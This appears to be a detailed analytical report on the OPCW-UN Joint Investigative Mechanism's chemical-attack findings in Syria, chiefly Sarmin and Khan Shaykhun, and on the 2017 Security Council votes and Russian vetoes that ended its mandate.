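Witnesses told investigators that at about 10.30 p.m. on 16 March a helicopter dropped two barrel bombs. One landed in a field. The other, 90 metres away, fell down the ventilation shaft of a half-built house into the basement, where a family of six was living. The parents, their three children and a grandmother all died.

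The Syrian government said that none of its aircraft had flown that day. It said that fighters from the jihadist group Jund al-Aqsa had been moving barrels of an unidentified liquid by road between Sarmin and Qmenas, and that one had fallen off in an accident, releasing gas that affected people in both places. It attributed the damage to the house to a cooking-gas cylinder. Another source suggested that a Syrian air strike had set fire to a depot holding ammunition and chemicals. The investigators found nothing to confirm either the strike or the depot explosion.

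The wind, blowing from the west at three metres per second, was evidence against the road accident explanation. Nobody could say exactly where the accident had happened. To affect people in Qmenas, the barrel would have had to fall within about 500 metres of the village centre, but gas released there would have passed south of Sarmin. An accident close to Sarmin could have affected the edge of the town, but not Qmenas or eastern Sarmin, where people also fell ill.

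The cooking-gas explanation was inconsistent with videos of the kitchen, which showed dishes still on the shelves and no blackened walls or other signs of fire. Specialists thought a heavy object had fallen on the structure and broken it. A ballistics expert also supported the unlikely-sounding account that the device had fallen down the ventilation shaft, which had a pale mark on one side where the device had probably struck.

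The remains indicated that the bomb was a metal barrel holding small canisters of the type used to refill refrigerators, with plastic bottles and detonating cord taped to them. The bottles had probably held potassium permanganate, a purple chemical used in water treatment that produces chlorine when mixed with hydrochloric acid. There was purple liquid on the floor. A laboratory found more chloride on the inside of the canisters than on the outside. In a piece of wood from the house, it also found bornyl chloride, which forms when chlorine or hydrochloric acid reacts with a substance in wood. The results strongly supported the presence of chlorine or a related compound, but could not establish the exact mixture.

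Eight witnesses heard at least one helicopter between 10.30 and 11 p.m. One had been listening to intercepted military radio and said that the pilot reported, "Sir, the barrels are at the terrorist area". A source that the Mechanism did not name said that a helicopter left the government's airbase near Latakia at 10.15, passed over Sarmin at about 10.50 and returned at 11.25. One expert estimated that the bomb weighed roughly 390 kilograms. The specialists ruled out a cannon or mortar as the means of launching it and thought a rocket launcher highly unlikely.

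The evidence had gaps. Nobody could document the full chain of custody for the samples, and some of them contained traces of TNT that the proposed design did not explain. Outsiders cannot check the flight times without knowing who supplied them. But the finding did not depend on any one of these items. The damage, the remnants, the laboratory results and the witness accounts all fitted a device dropped from the air, while the wind and the state of the kitchen contradicted the government's explanations. The Panel limited its conclusion to the house and blamed a Syrian armed forces helicopter.

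### The cases that stayed open

By August 2016 the Panel had reached a conclusion in three of the nine cases. It thought it was close to a conclusion in three more and had them investigated further. In one of these, Qmenas, it already believed that a helicopter had dropped something but could not tell whether it contained chlorine or explosives. By October it had further analysis of the crater and vegetation, and testimony from two people who had been near the impact. Based on this evidence, the Mechanism's *Fourth report* (2016) attributed responsibility in a fourth case.

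The other five stayed undecided:

- **Kafr Zita, 11 April 2014.** Both sides agreed that chlorine had been present, and up to 150 people may have been exposed to it. But investigators could not confirm any of the five alleged impact sites.
- **Kafr Zita, 18 April 2014.** The government admitted an air strike and said that a green gas had come out of an explosives store when it was hit. Someone had removed the remnants, so the Panel could not tell whether the bomb contained chlorine or had struck chlorine on the ground.
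- **Al-Tamanah, 29–30 April and 25–26 May 2014 (two cases).** Witnesses contradicted one another. Some described chlorine casualties, while others said that there had never been a chemical attack in the town and that armed men had raised false alarms, after which looters emptied the houses.
- **Binnish, 24 March 2015.** Investigators had a canister with traces of chlorine and a record of who had handled it, but could not link it to a particular strike.

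These results make it harder to argue that the Panel had decided in advance to blame the Syrian government. Both Kafr Zita cases involved a government air strike, chlorine and casualties, yet the Panel did not assign responsibility in either.

The Mechanism did not name individuals, although the Council had asked it to do so where feasible. Its Panel traced the helicopters in the three chlorine attacks to the Hama and Humaymim airbases and listed the squadrons stationed there, but it could not confirm who had commanded them. The government withheld details of its command structure, citing national security, and did not arrange meetings with the base commanders.

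### The interruption of 2016

The Mechanism's first year ended before it had finished its work. In September 2016 the Council granted a technical extension of the mandate, but only so that the staff could complete the fourth report. The Mechanism therefore closed its investigative office in The Hague and its liaison office in Damascus on 23 September. The extended mandate was due to expire on 31 October, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2016). A second extension gave Council members time to discuss a renewal, while a minimal staff remained in New York.

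On 17 November the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2319 (2016)*, which renewed the Mechanism's mandate for a year and left its task and methods unchanged. The Council also encouraged the Mechanism to consult UN counter-terrorism and non-proliferation bodies, and invited it to work with states in the region to identify any people or groups involved in chemical attacks who were linked to Islamic State or the Nusrah Front, another jihadist group.

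By then the investigative office needed new equipment and staff. In February 2017 Gamba expected it to be ready for work by March, almost six months after it had closed. The first new investigation, into Umm Hawsh, began only on 25 May. Part of that delay arose because the mechanism could investigate only confirmed incidents, and the Fact-Finding Mission's report on Umm Hawsh did not reach the Council until 4 May. When investigators took up the case, eight months had passed since the attack and nobody had preserved the scene.

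A one-year mandate and a late renewal stopped new investigations for months, without a veto by any permanent member. Mulet took over that spring, with Judy Cheng-Hopkins and Stefan Mogl as the other members of the Panel. On 26 October 2017, three weeks before the renewed mandate was due to end, they delivered their findings on Umm Hawsh and Khan Shaykhun.

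## Was the Khan Shaykhun finding sound?

The evidence that the Syrian air force dropped a sarin bomb on Khan Shaykhun was good, though it had more gaps than the Panel's word "confident" suggests. It was strongest on where the sarin's ingredients came from and weakest on which aircraft dropped the bomb. Several of Russia's criticisms of the investigation were fair, but none made another explanation more likely.

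The Fact-Finding Mission had already established that people in the town died of sarin. Its first team left for a neighbouring country within a day of the attack, because hospitals there had taken in some victims. The OPCW (2017) reported that inspectors attended autopsies on three people on 5 April and watched staff take blood from ten patients on 8 April. Tests on all three bodies and on seven of the ten patients showed exposure to sarin or a very similar substance. From medical records and witnesses, the Mission counted about 100 deaths and at least 200 survivors of acute poisoning.

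In its seventh report, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism examined eight scenarios for how the sarin reached Khan Shaykhun, including those that governments had put forward, and found that most of its evidence concerned three. An aircraft might have dropped a sarin bomb, somebody might have set off a sarin device on the ground so that the government would be blamed, or a Syrian air strike might have hit chemicals that an armed group was storing.

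Investigators found nothing to support the storage explanation. The Syrian government said its air strike took place around noon, some five hours after people fell ill. The supposed depot on the eastern edge of the town appeared to be a medical post where the Syria Civil Defence, a rescue organisation known as the White Helmets, had treated victims that morning. An armed group had reportedly kept ammunition and barrels in a house elsewhere in the town, and a bomb had damaged it, but samples the Syrian government took there contained no sarin.

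### The crater

Under either of the other explanations, the sarin came from a hole about 1.5 metres across and half a metre deep, in a road in the north of the town. The hole does not appear on a satellite image from the day before.

The Syrian government argued that somebody had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kilograms of explosive. Three forensic and defence institutes and two explosives specialists studied the photographs and videos for the Mechanism. They thought such a blast would have done far more damage. A metal cabinet three to five metres away had no significant holes, and a large piece of metal lay too deep in the crater. They thought the most likely cause was a heavy object moving at high speed, such as a bomb containing liquid and a small explosive charge, but they did not completely rule out a device on the ground. One specialist estimated that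 the object weighed 300 to 450 kilograms and fell from between 4,000 and 10,000 metres.

A piece of metal in the crater fitted the casing of an aerial bomb, but nobody recovered a tail fin. The crater also held a filler cap that, according to a source the Mechanism did not name, matched only Syrian chemical bombs.

### The aircraft

Two witnesses filmed the town from different angles between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m. Forensic institutes found no sign of manipulation. The videos show four plumes from explosions, and an aircraft can be heard. None of the plumes rose from the crater, so the footage is evidence of an air raid that morning but does not show the sarin bomb landing.

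The Syrian government supplied logbooks from the Shayrat airbase, 110 kilometres south of Khan Shaykhun. Two entries matched the time of the attack, but they recorded conventional bombing of places 8 and 18 kilometres from the town. One of the pilots told investigators that he had flown a Su-22, a Soviet-designed attack aircraft, and had come no closer than 7 to 9 kilometres to Khan Shaykhun. The government said the other pilot had since been shot down and was missing. A map from another source showed an aircraft about 5 kilometres away, while the American and French governments said a Syrian Su-22 had flown over the town.

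In April the Syrian government said publicly that its air force had bombed Khan Shaykhun around noon, but an air force representative later told the Mechanism that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

The Panel concluded that a Syrian aircraft had been in the "immediate vicinity" at the right time, but investigators had no specific information confirming whether a Su-22 from Shayrat had attacked the town. Mulet told the Council on 7 November that the Mechanism could not establish with certainty the type of aircraft or that it had taken off from Shayrat, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). The Mechanism also had not identified anyone within the Syrian government who was responsible.

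### The chemistry

Syria's weapons programme made sarin shortly before use by combining two main ingredients, one of which was methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF). The OPCW had taken samples of Syria's DF in 2014, before the rest of the stockpile was destroyed. The Mechanism asked a laboratory to compare the impurities in five of these samples with those in samples from Khan Shaykhun.

All the samples contained phosphorus hexafluoride. The laboratory found that this impurity forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is hard to handle outside a chemical plant. Another common method of making DF does not produce it, and distillation does not remove it. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. Sarin made from that DF contains two more groups of by-products, and the laboratory found both in the samples from the town.

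The Panel concluded that the DF had "very likely" come from Syria, but added that this did not identify who had released the sarin. Stolen Syrian DF would have left the same traces.

To stage the attack, an armed group would have had to obtain Syrian DF, make a large quantity of sarin, and release it during an air raid without causing the blast damage that the specialists expected. A Syrian bomb explains the same evidence with fewer assumptions, which is enough to meet the "sufficient" level of evidence that the Panel applied.

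However, some of the Panel's wording was too firm. The specialists said that a bomb had "most likely" made the crater, but the Panel stated in its list of findings, without qualification, that one did. Syria's representative, Bashar Ja'afari, made the opposite complaint, that the words "likely" and "unlikely" appear 32 times in the report. Those words described the evidence honestly, and the Panel should have kept them in its conclusions.

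### The missing site visit

In a letter dated 31 October, the Russian Federation (2017) called the report "amateurish" and objected first that nobody had investigated at the scene. The letter said the Fact-Finding Mission had refused to go despite security guarantees. Safronkov, the Russian deputy ambassador, told the Council that the UN's own security department had agreed on access with the groups controlling the area.

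Mulet had addressed the question in his briefing, before Safronkov spoke. He said the town was in a war zone and controlled by the Nusrah Front. The security department had warned of artillery fire and repeated air strikes, and had advised that a deal with the armed groups would not remove the risk. By then there was also less evidence to find, because somebody had disturbed the crater and later filled it with concrete.

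The Mechanism conceded that a visit would have had some value. Inspectors could have measured the crater, collected their own fragments and looked for the tail fin. The lack of a visit therefore weakens the evidence for a bomb, but it does not affect the autopsies or the blood tests.

The division of work between the two teams contributed to this loss. The Fact-Finding Mission had to determine only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. It could have tried to visit in April, but it decided that the blood samples were enough to determine this. The Mechanism needed evidence of who was responsible, but it had to wait for the Mission's report, which came almost three months after the attack.

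### Who handled the samples

Russia's second objection was that investigators could not show who had held the evidence between the crater and the laboratory. Unidentified people had removed the bomb fragments, and Russia suggested in the letter that these people might have brought the fragments from elsewhere in Syria. The Mechanism partly agreed, writing that the missing chain of custody "diminishes their probative value". The filler cap therefore deserves little weight, even if it came from a Syrian bomb.

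The objection is weaker against the finding that sarin was used. Inspectors were present when staff took samples from the bodies and patients abroad, and they kept the samples until they reached the OPCW's laboratory. They also received blood that doctors inside Syria had taken with no inspector present. DNA tests matched blood from two of these people to patients the inspectors had seen themselves.

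The Syrian government also handed over samples, which it said had come from a volunteer in the town. The government's laboratory and the OPCW's both found sarin in soil from the crater, along with hexamine, a chemical that Syria used in making sarin, according to Al-Bab (2017). The Century Foundation judged that agreement between the two sides' samples had helped to dispel concerns about custody. Mulet said that both sides' samples contained the chemical markers linking the sarin to Syria's stockpile.

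This makes it hard to claim that opposition groups tampered with the samples on their way to the laboratory. It doesn't rule out that somebody contaminated the crater before anyone collected soil from it. Safronkov suggested that this had happened, pointing to videos of White Helmets standing around the crater in cotton gloves, apparently unharmed. But other rescuers fell ill when they reached the scene, and at least two died.

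Russia also argued that another state could have copied Syria's sarin, since Syria had described its methods to the OPCW in 2013. Mulet said in his briefing that sarin with the same combination of markers would be very difficult to make, even for someone who knew the exact composition. Ja'afari suggested that the Americans might have kept some of the Syrian stock they were supposed to destroy on the *Cape Ray*. Neither Russia nor Syria offered evidence that anyone had copied the sarin or kept any of the stock.

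### The witnesses

The letter accused the Mechanism of a "credulous attitude" to unidentified witnesses, whose presence in the town nobody had confirmed. The Syrian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017) called them "suspicious witnesses provided by the terrorists".

Opposition groups and organisations close to them helped find many of the witnesses. But the Mechanism also interviewed Syrian officials and staff at Shayrat, and it recorded testimony that did not fit its conclusion. One witness woke to explosions at about 7 a.m. and said no aircraft flew over until around 11. Mulet said investigators had checked whether people were describing what they had seen themselves or repeating what others had said.

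Russia raised a better question about the network of spotters who warned residents of air raids. One spotter recalled an alert that an approaching Su-22 was probably carrying toxic chemicals. But rescuers said they did not know the attack was chemical when they arrived, and several witnesses said there had been no warning at all. The Mechanism could not reconcile these accounts and concluded that they neither supported nor excluded any of the three explanations.

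The finding did not depend heavily on the disputed testimony. The videos recorded an aircraft, and the Syrian government's own logbooks showed that its aircraft were flying at the time of the attack. Witness testimony mattered more for determining whether an aircraft had flown over the town or only near it.

### Could the aircraft have hit the town?

Safronkov told the Council that the Su-22's track ran parallel to Khan Shaykhun, so the pilot would have had to throw an unguided bomb sideways.

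An unguided bomb keeps moving forward as it falls. If an aircraft releases one in level flight at 4,000 metres and 900 kilometres an hour, the bomb takes nearly half a minute to land and travels about 7 kilometres, ignoring air resistance. A bomb released 5 kilometres away could therefore have reached the town, but only if the aircraft was heading towards it.

The Mechanism's expert thought a hit was possible, depending on the aircraft's altitude, speed and flight path. The report includes no calculation to support this opinion, although Russia said its own calculations showed the strike was impossible. This is the most serious of the objections, because the case against Syria depends on there being an aircraft that could have dropped the bomb.

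Safronkov's argument about the flight path is inconclusive because it depends on one track being complete and accurate. One of the Mechanism's maps showed the aircraft changing direction as it flew in a loop, and the American map showed an aircraft over the town at about 6.37 and 6.46 a.m. Safronkov also said that no witness had seen a military aircraft directly overhead, but the report mentions several witnesses who had seen or heard aircraft flying over the town.

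### Tests that nobody did

When investigators visited Shayrat in October 2017, they checked logbooks and photographed bombs but did not take samples. The Panel explained that the base covered about 10 square kilometres and that a single chemical bomb would have left too little trace to find unless they knew where to look.

Russia answered that they did know, because Syria had declared a chemical weapons store at the base in 2013. OPCW experts had also joined the visit, and suitable equipment was available in Damascus. The letter misreported the Panel's explanation as a shortage of experts and equipment, but its main point was reasonable. Sampling would have taken little effort, and a positive result would have filled the largest gap in the evidence, though a negative result six months after the attack would have proved little. The omission therefore does not count in Syria's favour.

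Safronkov also asked whether anyone had tested the metal fragments to identify the steel, or the crater for traces of explosive. The meeting record contains no answer from Mulet. Both tests could have helped distinguish a bomb from a device on the ground, although they would have depended on fragments and soil that others had collected.

### The hospital records

The Mechanism obtained medical records for 247 patients. The records listed 57 of them as admitted to one of five hospitals at 6.00, 6.20 or 6.40 a.m., which the investigators counted as before the attack. Other entries listed ten patients as reaching a hospital 125 kilometres from Khan Shaykhun by 7.00 a.m., and 42 as reaching one 30 kilometres away by the same time.

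Russia argued that careless record-keeping might explain a few such entries but not almost a quarter of all entries, and saw them as a sign that the attack was staged. It also claimed that the Mechanism had blamed poor records, but the Mechanism wrote that it "did not investigate those discrepancies" and could not tell whether they came from staging or from record-keeping in chaotic conditions. Mulet then told the Council that the irregularities in the case "were scrutinized", which was not true of these discrepancies.

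This was a serious lapse. Investigators could have asked the hospitals how and when staff had filled in the times. The round figures may mean that somebody estimated them afterwards, but nobody checked. Still, the Mechanism did not use these records to time the attack, and false admission times would not explain how sarin got into the victims' blood. The records raise some doubt about whether the attack was staged, but they are weak evidence that it was.

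Two other medical objections have simpler answers. One patient's urine tested positive but the blood tested negative, which experts called impossible. The Mechanism thought the samples had most likely been contaminated during collection, which the inspectors had not witnessed. Russia also pointed to photographs of children with wide pupils, because sarin makes pupils contract. But doctors had given many victims atropine, an antidote that widens the pupils.

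### The Commission of Inquiry

The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, which investigates wartime abuses for the UN Human Rights Council, had already reached the same conclusion. It interviewed 43 people and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces had dropped a sarin bomb at about 6.45 a.m. It counted at least 83 dead, 28 of them children.

The Commission was more definite than the Mechanism about the aircraft. Witnesses described a Su-22 making two passes over the town, and only the Syrian air force flew that type. Spotters had reported two Su-22s leaving Shayrat at 6.26. The Commission also explained that bombing a depot could not have caused so many deaths, because the explosion would have burned most of the sarin or driven it into the rubble. It would also have left the building heavily contaminated.

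This supports the finding but is only partly independent, since the Commission relied on the OPCW's samples and may have heard some of the same witnesses. The two investigations also differ on details. The Commission's witnesses saw the aircraft flying low, whereas the Mechanism's specialist thought the bomb had fallen from at least 4,000 metres. The Commission also favoured a smaller bomb, in the 250-kilogram class.

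Later evidence about another attack fits the same pattern. Al-Bab (2020) reported the OPCW's finding that a Syrian Su-22 from Shayrat dropped a sarin bomb on Ltamenah on 30 March 2017, five days before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The bomb affected about 60 people.

### Doubts from countries that wanted the work to continue

Ethiopia, Egypt and Kazakhstan, which had abstained on the sanctions draft in February, also had reservations about the report. Kazakhstan's representative said the conclusions about the Syrian air force were "not thoroughly convincing". Egypt's representative noted that the Mechanism had started months late and had not reached the site, but welcomed what it had done within its means.

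Ethiopia's representative discussed the report in the most detail. He asked how the Panel could be confident when it had not ruled out other causes for the crater or confirmed an attack by a Su-22, and called its findings "not definitive". He misread the report when he said that the Panel wanted further study of the link to Syria's stockpile. The Panel's remark was about sarin from earlier attacks.

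None of the three thought these problems justified closing the Mechanism. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan called for its renewal, and Egypt had recently supported extending it for another year. Japan's representative said the Mechanism "should not halt its operations while enhancing its capabilities". Safronkov himself said Russia wanted to extend the mandate with changes, though he warned that without them the Mechanism would remain a tool for settling accounts with Syria.

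Faulty methods justify ending an investigative body only if it cannot or will not correct them. Syria in effect claimed this of the Mechanism when it said that the report followed American and Western instructions. But a body following such instructions would hardly have left five earlier cases undecided, or published the hospital times that Russia then used against it. The Mechanism had also said that it might still visit Khan Shaykhun if conditions improved. Its staff could have questioned the hospitals and published the bomb calculation much sooner if their mandate had continued after 16 November.

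## How did the Mechanism's mandate end in 2017?

The Mechanism's mandate ran until midnight on 17 November 2017. In the four weeks before that, the Security Council voted on four drafts that would have extended it. Russia vetoed three of them. The other, which Russia had written, received four of the nine votes it needed. Russia said throughout that it wanted to keep the Mechanism, but on different terms.

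### Before or after the report?

On 24 October the United States put a one-year renewal to the vote, with forty other countries as co-sponsors. The Mechanism was due to deliver its findings on Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh two days later. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, moved to adjourn the meeting until 7 November so that members could discuss the report first. The procedural motion needed nine votes but received only four, from Russia, Bolivia, China and Kazakhstan. Eight members voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Senegal abstained.

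Nebenzia probably knew he would lose the vote to postpone. Sievers and Daws (2017) suggest in *Russian effort to postpone voting on Joint Investigative Mechanism for Syria fails* that he wanted to emphasize that timing was a reason for the coming veto. The vote also showed that seven of the fifteen members had not opposed a delay.

The Council then voted on the renewal itself. Eleven members supported it, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

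Nebenzia argued that the Council should read and discuss the report before deciding on the mandate. Deciding first would "put the cart before the horse", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The mandate still had more than three weeks to run, so a short delay would not interrupt the work. Matthew Rycroft, the British ambassador, replied that tying the renewal to the report politicized it. Egypt, which voted for the October draft, later explained its vote in a similar way, saying that the Council should settle the future of an investigative body separately from whether it agrees with the body's findings.

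There was also a practical reason to hurry. The Mechanism had lost staff and months of work because its 2016 renewal came late. Uruguay's ambassador, Elbio Rosselli, said the Mechanism's employees needed to know whether they would still have jobs in a month. Nebenzia answered that sympathy for the staff was not a matter for the Council.

Taken alone, Russia's position on timing was reasonable. A government can fairly want to see an investigator's latest work before extending the mandate, and waiting has sometimes helped the Council agree. In December 1990, the Soviet Union persuaded the Council three times to postpone a vote on a draft about Palestinians in occupied territory, and members then adopted a text unanimously.

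Waiting for the report can explain at most Russia's first veto. Nebenzia said that Russia was ready to return to the renewal once the Council had discussed the report. The Council discussed it on 7 November, and Russia vetoed two more renewals in the next ten days. Russia had also complained of "fundamental" flaws in the investigation in a letter of 6 October, before the report came out.

### The rival drafts

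By 2 November Russia had its own draft. UN Report's blog post *Russian draft calls on JIM to "reevaluate earlier assessments, conclusions"* (2017) reproduces an early version. The United States revised its text three times. The final version, the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017) of 16 November, had six co-sponsors.

| Subject | US draft, 16 November | Russian draft, early November |
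|---|---|---|
| Length of mandate | 12 months | Six months |
| Site visits | Investigators travel where they judge access justified and safe; all parties should pause fighting to let them in | A team goes to Khan Shaykhun as soon as possible, and another goes to the Shayrat airbase at once to take samples |
| Findings made without a visit | Allowed, under the Mechanism's existing three levels of evidence | Held back until a full investigation at the site is possible |
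| Past findings | The Council takes note of three earlier reports, "in particular" the one on Khan Shaykhun | The Mechanism re-evaluates its earlier conclusions, especially on Sarmin |
| Non-state actors | The Mechanism consults UN counter-terrorism bodies about confirmed attacks | The same consultation, plus two reports on trends in chemical activity by armed groups |
| Reporting | First report within 90 days, later ones as appropriate | Reports by 1 February and 1 May 2018 |
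| Review of methods | A general call for high standards | The UN Secretary-General recommends improvements within 20 days, for the Council to authorize |

Russia later softened two of these points. Nebenzia said the final version extended the mandate by a full year and asked the Mechanism to reconsider only Sarmin. He found it unbelievable that a barrel bomb had fallen down a ventilation shaft there.

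The two drafts had more in common than speakers suggested. Both encouraged the Mechanism to look into armed groups and supported visits by investigators to the sites of attacks. The US draft noted that Syria had suggested a visit to Khan Shaykhun, and it encouraged the Mechanism to tell the Council when it could not reach a site safely. Those passages partly addressed Russia's complaint.

The United States and Russia differed over who would decide how the Mechanism investigated. The US draft supported investigators working "in a manner they deem appropriate". Russia wanted the Council to order particular visits and to require the Mechanism to use the full range of methods in the Chemical Weapons Convention, including sampling and interviews at the site. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador, said this would let any Council member "micromanage" the Mechanism. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador,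 answered that Russia only wanted to set clear rules and would not infringe on the investigators' independence.

The clause that would have done the most damage asked the Mechanism to "retain", or hold back, any finding that did not rest on an investigation at the scene. Nebenzia confirmed on 16 November that the final text kept this idea. The Mechanism had not visited the scene of any attack for which it assigned responsibility, so under such a rule it could have published none of its six attributions, including the two against Islamic State. Anyone who controlled the ground, or could shell the road to it, could have delayed a finding indefinitely. Russia's aim of better evidence was sound, but a rule that lowered confidence in findings made without a site visit would have served that aim and still let the Mechanism publish them.

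The US text had a weakness too. Its preamble drew attention to the Khan Shaykhun findings and recalled the Council's promise to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply with the disarmament deal. In diplomatic language, "taking note" of a report does not require agreement with it, but a member that rejected the findings still had to vote for a text that placed them close to a threat of sanctions. Egypt had voted for the October draft, which would only have renewed the mandate, but it abstained on this one, complaining that both new drafts mixed the renewal with the contents of the report.

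Rycroft's criticism of Russia's draft went too far when he said that Russia wanted the Mechanism to "listen only to Syrian-approved witnesses and Syrian accounts". The early version required investigators to collect and analyse all the information that Syria provided, but it did not require them to ignore other sources, and it also called on all other states to supply information.

### Two defeats on 16 November

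Before the meeting on 16 November, Security Council Report predicted that neither draft would pass, because Russia would probably veto the American one and the Russian one would not get nine votes. Members still began by arguing over which to vote on first. The record of the UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017) contains the full exchange.

Under its rules, the Council votes on drafts in the order members submit them. Russia had submitted its draft first, on 7 November, but Nebenzia wanted the Council to vote on it second. He said that going first was a privilege a sponsor could decline. Haley read out the rule and asked members to follow it.

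The order of the votes could not change whether either draft passed, but it probably affected who would get the blame for ending the Mechanism. If Russia vetoed the American draft first, the Russian draft would become the last chance to save the Mechanism, and whoever voted against it would seem responsible. Russia would seem responsible if its own draft failed first and it then vetoed the American one.

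Only Bolivia and China supported Nebenzia's request. Seven members voted against it and five abstained. He then withdrew the draft, as the rules allow before voting on a text begins, and only the American draft remained.

The draft received eleven votes in favor. Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Egypt abstained. The tally was the same as in October, but Kazakhstan had switched from abstaining to voting yes, and Egypt from voting yes to abstaining. Ethiopia's ambassador, Tekeda Alemu, said his country had doubted whether the Mechanism was ready to draw the conclusions in its report, but voted yes because the United States had been flexible on this point.

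Haley complained that Russia had planned to veto the draft all along, even while the United States was changing it to meet Russian concerns. Nebenzia said it was "true" that Russia had ruled out the draft from the outset because it entrenched the Mechanism's errors, and he called the changes cosmetic. He denied that Russia had refused to talk, saying its experts had met the Americans at least three times.

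Bolivia then revived the withdrawn Russian draft. The Council's rules let a member that has seconded a withdrawn draft insist on a vote, and Bolivia's ambassador, Sacha Llorentty, had put his country's support for the text on record at the start of the meeting. The president suspended the meeting for about twenty minutes so that staff could prepare the text as a Bolivian draft. Russia therefore got the voting order it had asked for (Sievers and Daws, 2017, *Russian Federation and Bolivia use Rule 35 to change voting order*). Haley accused Bolivia of trying to trick the Council, and Llorentty said Bolivia would not apologise for using the rules.

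Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voted for the draft. France, Italy, Sweden, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Japan and Senegal abstained. These names come from the official record. A press summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Resolutions on Investigative Mechanism in Syria* (2017), lists Japan and Ukraine as both voting against and abstaining.

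Haley also argued that Russia had found no flaws in the Mechanism when the Mechanism blamed Islamic State. That was not quite true by the end of the meeting, because Nebenzia ridiculed the finding that Islamic State was responsible for the Umm Hawsh attack. He said the only evidence was that Islamic State had used mustard gas before and the other force nearby had not. He left out the range and direction of the mortar shells, which were the Mechanism's main evidence. His criticism shows that Russia was prepared to attack a finding against the jihadists, at least once it was trying to discredit the whole report.

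### Japan's last attempt

Rycroft had said the Mechanism had reached "the end of the road". Alemu disagreed, pointing out that there was still a day left, and suggested a technical rollover.

On 17 November, Japan proposed extending the mandate by one month. Its draft also asked the Secretary-General to report on how to improve the Mechanism's structure and methods, taking Council members' views into account. The Council met at 6.20 p.m., less than six hours before the mandate ran out. Twelve members, including Egypt, voted yes, and China abstained. Russia and Bolivia voted against, although Bolivia's ambassador, Sacha Llorentty, said that his country endorsed many of the principles in the draft.

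In the record of the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), Haley said that Japan had included a provision "virtually identical" to one in Russia's own draft, and that both called on the Secretary-General to gather recommendations for strengthening the Mechanism. She invited members to compare the two texts.

The comparison is fair on procedure. In both cases the Secretary-General would have proposed improvements and the Council would have considered them, so it is hard to see how Russia could object to the review itself. But in the early version of Russia's draft, the Secretary-General was to recommend further measures "in the light of this resolution", which had already imposed Russia's rules on site visits and withheld findings. That review would have built on Russia's conditions, while Japan's left them open and might have rejected them.

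Nebenzia gave two main reasons for the veto. He said that, especially after the report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia would accept no extension, however short, until the Council fixed the Mechanism's basic faults. He also said that Japan had given the Secretary-General an impossible task, because Council members' views were in many respects "diametrically opposed".

The second reason is weak, because opposed views are a good reason to ask someone outside the dispute for proposals, and Russia could have rejected them. The first amounts to saying that Russia preferred no Mechanism to one that continued for a month on its existing terms. Japan's draft did not call on Russia to accept the Khan Shaykhun finding, and Russia could have vetoed a longer renewal in December if talks had failed. By vetoing the extension, Russia gave up time in which it might have won some of the changes it wanted.

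Nebenzia told the Council not to "create drama" over the end of the Mechanism, saying that members could still discuss reviving it and that the Russian draft was still open for consideration. But Volodymyr Yelchenko of Ukraine warned that after midnight there would be no mandate left to extend and members would have to start over.

At Sweden's request, members went straight from the chamber into informal consultations. They did not agree on a renewal, and the mandate expired at midnight.

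The Mechanism left much of its potential work undone. Sweden's ambassador, Olof Skoog, had told the Council the day before that the OPCW was still examining some 60 allegations of chemical attacks. Not all were ready for attribution, but the Fact-Finding Mission had already confirmed that sarin was used at Ltamenah, and Skoog named that attack as one the Mechanism could have investigated next.

### Who was to blame?

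Russia denied responsibility. On 17 November Nebenzia said that the Western states had shut the Mechanism down the day before, when they voted against the draft from Russia, China and Bolivia. He claimed that three permanent members had "effectively vetoed" it.

The draft failed because it had only four of the nine votes it needed. It would still have had four if France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all abstained, and only seven if all three had voted in favour. The UN's *Draft resolution* (2017) catalogue entry attributes the defeat to a lack of votes.

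Nebenzia could have made the better argument that the three Western permanent members would very probably have vetoed Russia's draft if it had reached nine votes, and that their opposition may have discouraged others from supporting it. But most elected members had objections of their own. Japan did not accept what the draft said about the Mechanism's past work. Egypt thought it tied the renewal too closely to the findings, and Ukraine complained that Russia had not opened the text to negotiation. Of the ten elected members, only Bolivia and Kazakhstan voted for it.

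Russia also said that the sponsors had forced it to veto on 24 October, when the Council did not need to vote. This complaint has some merit. The sponsors went ahead although they expected to lose, and several ambassadors arrived with statements prepared for a veto. Pressing the vote early exposed Russia's position and did not help produce a compromise. But Russia could have abstained and argued for changes while the mandate continued for another year.

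Japan's draft contained neither the American reference to the Khan Shaykhun findings nor Russia's restrictions on investigators. The United States, Britain and France voted for it, and it received three more votes than it needed, so it failed only because Russia vetoed it. This makes it hard to keep describing the dispute as two groups of states each rejecting the other's conditions, as one could up to 16 November.

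### China's abstentions

China abstained on all three drafts that Russia vetoed. In October its deputy ambassador, Wu Haitao, said that, for the sake of unity, the Council should have accommodated members who wanted to keep discussing improvements. On 16 November he praised parts of the American draft but said that it did not fully address some members' "legitimate concerns" about working methods. He noted that the Mechanism had visited neither Khan Shaykhun nor Umm Hawsh. The next day he said that forcing a vote amid major differences would not help resolve the chemical weapons issue or advance the peace talks.

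China was less neutral than its three abstentions suggest, because it supported Russia on every vote where it could do so without casting a veto. It backed Russia's attempts to adjourn in October and to change the voting order in November. It also co-sponsored the Russian draft before Russia withdrew it, and voted for the same text when Bolivia reintroduced it.

Wu said that China wanted the Mechanism to continue with better methods. He did not repeat Russia's claims that the investigators were unprofessional or that the Khan Shaykhun finding was impossible. His remarks on site visits fit China's position and explain why it preferred the Russian draft to the American one, but not why it abstained on Japan's draft, which would have extended the Mechanism's mandate while the Secretary-General looked for better methods.

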